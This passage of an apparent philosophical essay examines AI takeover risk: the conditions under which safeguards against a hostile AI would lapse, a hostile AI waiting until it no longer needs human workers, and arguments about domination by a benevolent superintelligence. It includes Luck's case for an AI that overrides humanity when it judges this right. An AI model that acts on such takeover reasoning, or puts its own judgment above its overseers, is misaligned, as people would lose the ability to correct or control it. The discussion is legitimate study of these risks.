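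Even a hostile AI would therefore have a strong reason to wait while it depended on human workers. But this dependence mainly protects the workers the AI needs, who are a small part of humanity. It would end once robots could do their jobs, even if the robots were no cleverer than the people they replaced.

One could still hope that the two sides would remain useful to each other, as many species do in what biologists call mutualism. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and usually leave the young alone. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of their attempts among the monkeys, but only 25% elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein give the example of small fish that swim safely into predators' mouths to clean their teeth. Humans also ignore most species, such as the many kinds of plankton, so one could argue that peace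 between species is the norm and that AI would probably follow it.

The fact that most species coexist is weak evidence that humans would be safe alongside a more powerful entity, because most pairs of species rarely want the same thing or are too weak to destroy each other. The relevant cases are those in which a much stronger species wanted something a weaker one had, or wanted to eat it. Most of the largest land animals, for example, died out after they encountered humans. Predators tolerate cleaner fish because they can't clean their own teeth, but an AI that relied on human workers could invent a replacement for them.

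A species can also lose its independence through mutualism. Grace mentions the fungus that leafcutter ants grow for food. The ants fully domesticated it about 15 million years ago, and it no longer produces spores, so it relies on the ants to spread it.

### When each protection would lapse

An entity would not escape these restraints by reaching some particular level of intelligence. It would have to become able to do certain things.

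| Protection | It would lapse once the entity could |
|---|---|
| Dependence on human supply chains | Run mines, factories and power stations with its own machines |
| Trade | Get everything people sell more cheaply elsewhere, or gain more from their land and energy than from their work |
| Contract and property rights | Defy or control the courts and police at little cost |
| Retaliation | Win quickly, with little risk and little damage to what it wants |
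| Alliances with other AI systems | Offer those systems more than humans could |

Aliens who could travel between stars would already meet the first condition and probably most of the others. An AI would start out completely dependent on people, which gives them time to act before it could meet those conditions. But several protections could disappear together. AI systems that could run their own economy would no longer need human supply chains, and people would have much less to offer them as trading partners or allies. The threat of retaliation might protect people for longer, because destroying a data centre takes far less skill than building one.

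## Whether a benevolent superior would still be a concern

Samuel Butler called for war against the machines even though he expected them to treat people kindly. His position makes sense only if people would lose something important by living under a kind superior. Some philosophers argue that people would lose their freedom. Others reply that the loss might be worth it, or that the superior might have a right to its position.

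### Three ways to lose power

Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment:

- Domination: another agent has illegitimate power-over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build good day-to-day lives, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity as a species loses its influence over the large decisions that shape civilisation.

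In one of his examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans are disenfranchised, because they have no say in nearly everything that happens from then on, but not incapacitated, because they can still live well.

Whether the AI systems also dominate people depends on why they leave the Earth alone. If human weapons deter them, they can't interfere at will. Daily life on Earth might be the same if they were merely being generous, but then they could change their minds and interfere.

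| Case | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs the galaxy, but human weapons protect the Earth | No | No | Yes |
| AI runs the galaxy and spares the Earth out of kindness | Yes, but unused | No | Yes |
| AI takes most land and energy but gives people no orders | Yes, but unused | Yes | Probably |
| A human dictator rules through AI that always obeys | Yes, by the dictator | Depends on the dictator | No |

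The last row reflects Bales's definition of disenfranchisement as a loss for the whole species, under which even one dictator's whims count as human influence. Humanity could therefore keep control of its future even if almost every individual lost their say in it.

It is also unclear how bad disenfranchisement would be by itself. Many people might not mind having no say in what happens thousands of light years away, especially if the AI civilisation there were good. But Bales points out that disenfranchisement would remove a safeguard against extinction, because people who want humanity to survive make many of today's important decisions.

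### Freedom as non-domination

In a view made famous by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. Philip Pettit, who revived a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, thinks this is not enough. A slave with a kind or lazy owner might do as they like for years, but the owner could end that at any moment.

In Pettit's account, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can choose it at will, without having to consider the interests or opinions of the people it affects. A tax inspector interferes in people's lives, but does not dominate them if the law limits what the inspector can do and citizens can challenge both the decision and the law.

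Pettit compares domination to riding a horse. The rider may let the horse go wherever it likes, but the horse still wears a bridle. He also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

There is a practical reason to worry about power that nobody is using, which is that kindness may not last. If there is a constant probability p each year that a ruler turns against its subjects, the chance that it stays kind for n years is:

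(1 − p)ⁿ

If a benevolent superior had a 1% chance each year of ceasing to be benevolent, the chance of it staying benevolent for a century would be about 37%. Pettit objects to the dependence itself, so his objection would apply even if the risk were zero. People who depend on someone's goodwill have reason to watch that person's moods and avoid giving offence, and they have no standing to insist on anything.

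### Sparrow's argument

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster, however kind the computers were. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in premises, roughly as follows:

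1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. A more promising idea, which he takes from Russell, is that the AI could ask people what they want and then carry it out. But Sparrow thinks consulting people is not enough, because they could not overthrow a superintelligence that ignored them, the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government.

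Developers might instead try to build an AI that could never want to harm people. Sparrow accepts that people might stay free if the AI's design made harmful desires impossible, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. Locking in the AI's motives would also lock in its idea of what is good for people, which might be wrong. He also wonders whether an AI with such limits would be an agent. Luck points out that most people are agents even though they are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.

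The fourth premise is hard to deny for anything more powerful than humanity, since such an entity could by definition decide important outcomes even if all humans opposed it. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether domination is always bad, and bad enough to outweigh everything else.

### Coaches, parents and gentle giants

Amy Allen gives the example of an honourable coach, who has power over players who have agreed to it and benefit from it. Bales finds two possible tests in Allen's work for when power over someone is domination. Under the first, it is domination unless the holder uses it for that person's benefit. Under the second, it is not domination if the person benefits, whatever the holder's purpose. An AI that hired people purely for its own purposes but paid them well would be dominating them under the first test, but might not be under the second.

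Pettit would ask whether the players could challenge the coach's decisions. In an ordinary team, they can complain or leave. An AI that trained people just as well, but that nobody could leave or dismiss, would pass both of Allen's tests and fail Pettit's. The coach example shows that power over others can be harmless, but not that it would be harmless if people couldn't escape it.

Parents are a harder case for Sparrow. They can interfere in almost anything a small child does, and the child can't dismiss them, but few people think children would be better off without parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing this power would deprive children of good care and intimacy, which matter more than being free of it. She thinks parents should dominate their children as little as good care allows.

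But parents' power over their children normally ends when the children grow up, and laws against abuse limit it until then. People would have neither protection under a superintelligence that nobody could restrain. Luck accepts that adults don't have children's particular vulnerabilities, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable.

Critics of Pettit also worry that his definition makes domination far too common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), their examples include gentle giants who could overpower their neighbours and devoted carers who could hurt their patients. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman suggests that only actual or attempted interference should count. Pettit's defenders can reply that a carer has less power to hurt a patient if doing so would mean prison. This reply seems right about carers, but it doesn't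 apply to an AI that no police force could arrest. A superintelligence is therefore one of the clearest cases of domination on Pettit's account, even if the account has trouble with cases like the gentle giant.

The political scientist Ian Shapiro raises a different problem with the example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children, but is known to attack only the black ones. If the capacity to interfere is all that matters, the bully dominates every smaller child equally, yet the black children are clearly worse off. Similarly, a kind superintelligence and a cruel one might dominate people to the same extent, but people should still prefer the kind one. Sparrow gives a good reason to think that people would lose something under the kind one, but he does not show that they would lose as much as under the cruel one.

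### Rules that people can enforce

Domination comes in degrees, and rules can reduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a society that lets a powerful person put a weaker one in the stocks but reliably prevents whipping. The weaker person is still at the other's mercy, but less so than if whipping were also allowed. The political theorist Frank Lovett argues that any public constraint of this kind can reduce domination, even if nobody voted for it.

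It also matters who makes the rules. Under apartheid in South Africa, laws limited what individual white people could do, but black people had almost no say in those laws, which made white people more powerful as a group. An AI society could likewise have laws that limit individual AIs and still dominate humans.

Bales suggests that AI systems that care about people might set up institutions to protect people from other systems. This would make people safer, but they would still depend on the goodwill of the systems in charge. Lovett denies that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all.

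By Pettit's standard, people would be free only if they could enforce the rules themselves, for example by controlling the electricity supply or by having enough AI systems that reliably obeyed them. But if they could do this, the AI would not be more powerful than humanity. Enforceable institutions protect people's freedom by preventing anything from becoming their superior, so these institutions have to be in place before a superior exists.

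### Whether a good ruler would be worth it

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in people's choices, and nobody could overthrow such a God. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should hope that God doesn't exist. They should also hope that there are no wise, benevolent aliens who could interfere on Earth but would do so only when it was right. Luck finds this second hope suspect.

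Luck then imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. An AI that can't act against human interests lets them do it, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. A friendly AI that can act against human interests stops them. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although only the second AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be without preventing a good ruler from interfering when it is right.

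These examples are a good reply to the view that freedom from domination always comes first. But in each of them the ruler is right by stipulation. God is good by definition in Luck's example, whereas people would have to judge an AI's character before they gave up the ability to correct it. An AI that wrongly thought it was preventing an atrocity would be as hard to stop as one that was right. Luck and Sparrow both accept that freedom can be traded for other things. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and Sparrow thinks people should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but only if the benefits were spectacular.

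### Minds with stronger claims than ours

If AI systems were conscious, or had moral status for some other reason, their interests would matter as well as those of humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) consider two ways their claims could exceed those of humans. A "super-beneficiary" would be far better than any human at turning resources into well-being. A "super-patient" would have higher moral status, so its interests would count for more than equally strong human ones. The second idea is more controversial, because many people think nobody can have higher moral status than a human being.

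Shulman and Bostrom describe many ways to create super-beneficiaries. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Fast hardware might let a digital mind experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Its pleasures could also be more intense. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of reproducing, while no single meal improves that chance by a comparable amount, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Designers of digital minds would not have to copy this imbalance.

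Some of the other ways depend on disputed theories of well-being. If well-being is just getting what one wants, a mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist would be doing very well, which is hard to believe. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* also objects that the paper it responds to seems to confuse the claims of individuals with those of groups. A trillion digital minds might together have a much stronger claim than humanity, even if each one's claim were no stronger than a single person's.

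Numbers alone could cause problems for ordinary ideas of fairness. Suppose a government has $80 trillion a year to share among eight billion people, which gives them $10,000 each. If 792 billion digital minds are then given an equal right to the money, everyone gets $100 a year. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but a human could starve on it. If each mind also had one vote, the digital minds would control the government and could change the laws on property.

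If AIs had the same moral status as humans and outnumbered them, that would be a more serious argument for AI rule than superior intelligence is. Neither brilliance nor great need gives someone the right to govern others. But a majority in a democracy does have a claim to political power, and it would be hard to explain why beings with the same moral status as humans should have no vote.

Digital minds could have equal status and still face limits on copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would probably limit how many they made. If people could copy themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with all their copies. Applying similar rules to digital minds would not be discrimination.

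### Sharing resources without giving up everything

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the resources of a very rich future: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For someone who cared only about total well-being, the third would be about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom think it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because the total would be so large. For example, 0.01% of the sun's output is about 200,000 times the light that reaches the Earth.

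The compromise would be much like Bales's example of a humanity that flourishes on Earth while AI runs the galaxy. It would disenfranchise humans without incapacitating them, and might do so fairly. The hard part would be making it last once digital minds outnumbered humans and thought much faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. But humans would then depend on that majority's goodwill, which is what Pettit and Sparrow object to.

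It is also debatable whether designing minds to want this is ethical. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect their parents' property. Shulman and Bostrom reply that developers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since it has no natural ones.

The compromise would not satisfy someone determined to maximise total well-being above all else. Suppose a plan that leaves humans their 0.01% has a 90% chance of success, while one that sacrifices humanity has a 91% chance. A strict maximiser would choose the second because it is more likely to succeed and leaves the humans' 0.01% for super-beneficiaries. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. The example shows how such reasoning could lead someone to take that risk, but not that anyone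 at these companies would act on it.

A duty to share resources with existing digital minds would not imply a duty to create such minds. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. If he was right, failing to create super-beneficiaries wrongs nobody, and existing humans may refuse to create rivals for their resources. But a strict version of this view also implies that people have no duty to reduce climate change for the sake of future generations, which few accept. Bales takes a more modest position. He thinks it might be just for AI systems with moral status to have most of the influence in a mixed society if they outnumber humans, but that this does not make such a society desirable when people are still deciding whether to create it.

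### Fellow creatures

People who expect a conflict with AI may overlook its interests. Carlsmith wants people to see AI systems as fellow creatures too, and admires the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the filmmaker Craig Foster slowly and gently gains the trust of a wild octopus. But Carlsmith notes that Foster had little to fear because he was more powerful than the octopus.

Carlsmith's other example is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and refused to carry bear spray or put up electric fences. A bear killed him and his girlfriend in 2003. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, but they did not see him that way. AI could be even harder to judge, because companies train it to seem human and it might have reasons to appear friendlier or more conscious than it is.

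Carlsmith wants people to keep in mind that an AI could both have moral status and be dangerous. Evidence that it has one of these properties would not rule out the other. An enemy soldier, for example, has fears and a family, but others may still have to stop him.

Karnofsky makes a similar point in Cold Takes, in reply to the suggestion that an AI victory might be fine because AIs have rights too. He agrees that they may deserve rights and would welcome a compromise that respected them. But if AIs could defeat humanity completely, he would expect them to run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have. They might not care about beauty or try to prevent suffering, including that of other AIs. Having full moral status would not make their conquest just, any more than it did for human conquerors.

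### Whether "superhuman" AI is superior to people

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman". At a 2023 conference, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio expected AI to beat people at a "vast array of tasks". Vallor thinks this reduces a human being to a versatile machine for completing tasks.

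She points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people. Superman deserves the name, in her view, because he also loves, grieves and doubts, and does so more deeply than ordinary people. She links careless use of the word to a long history of employers valuing workers only for their output, which labour movements opposed in the name of dignity and justice.

Vallor is right that ability is not the same as worth. People with severe disabilities don't matter less than chess champions, and humans would not matter less if machines did every job better. Her objection also counts against the view that superior performance gives AI a right to rule. If she is right that AI systems have no feelings, they can't be super-beneficiaries on any theory that equates well-being with pleasure. But she is more confident that they have no feelings than the evidence allows, and later systems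 might have them.

Her objection does little to show that people would be safe. The second species argument depends on what an entity could do, and a machine with no inner life could still take control of land, energy and weapons. If it did, people would lose their freedom.
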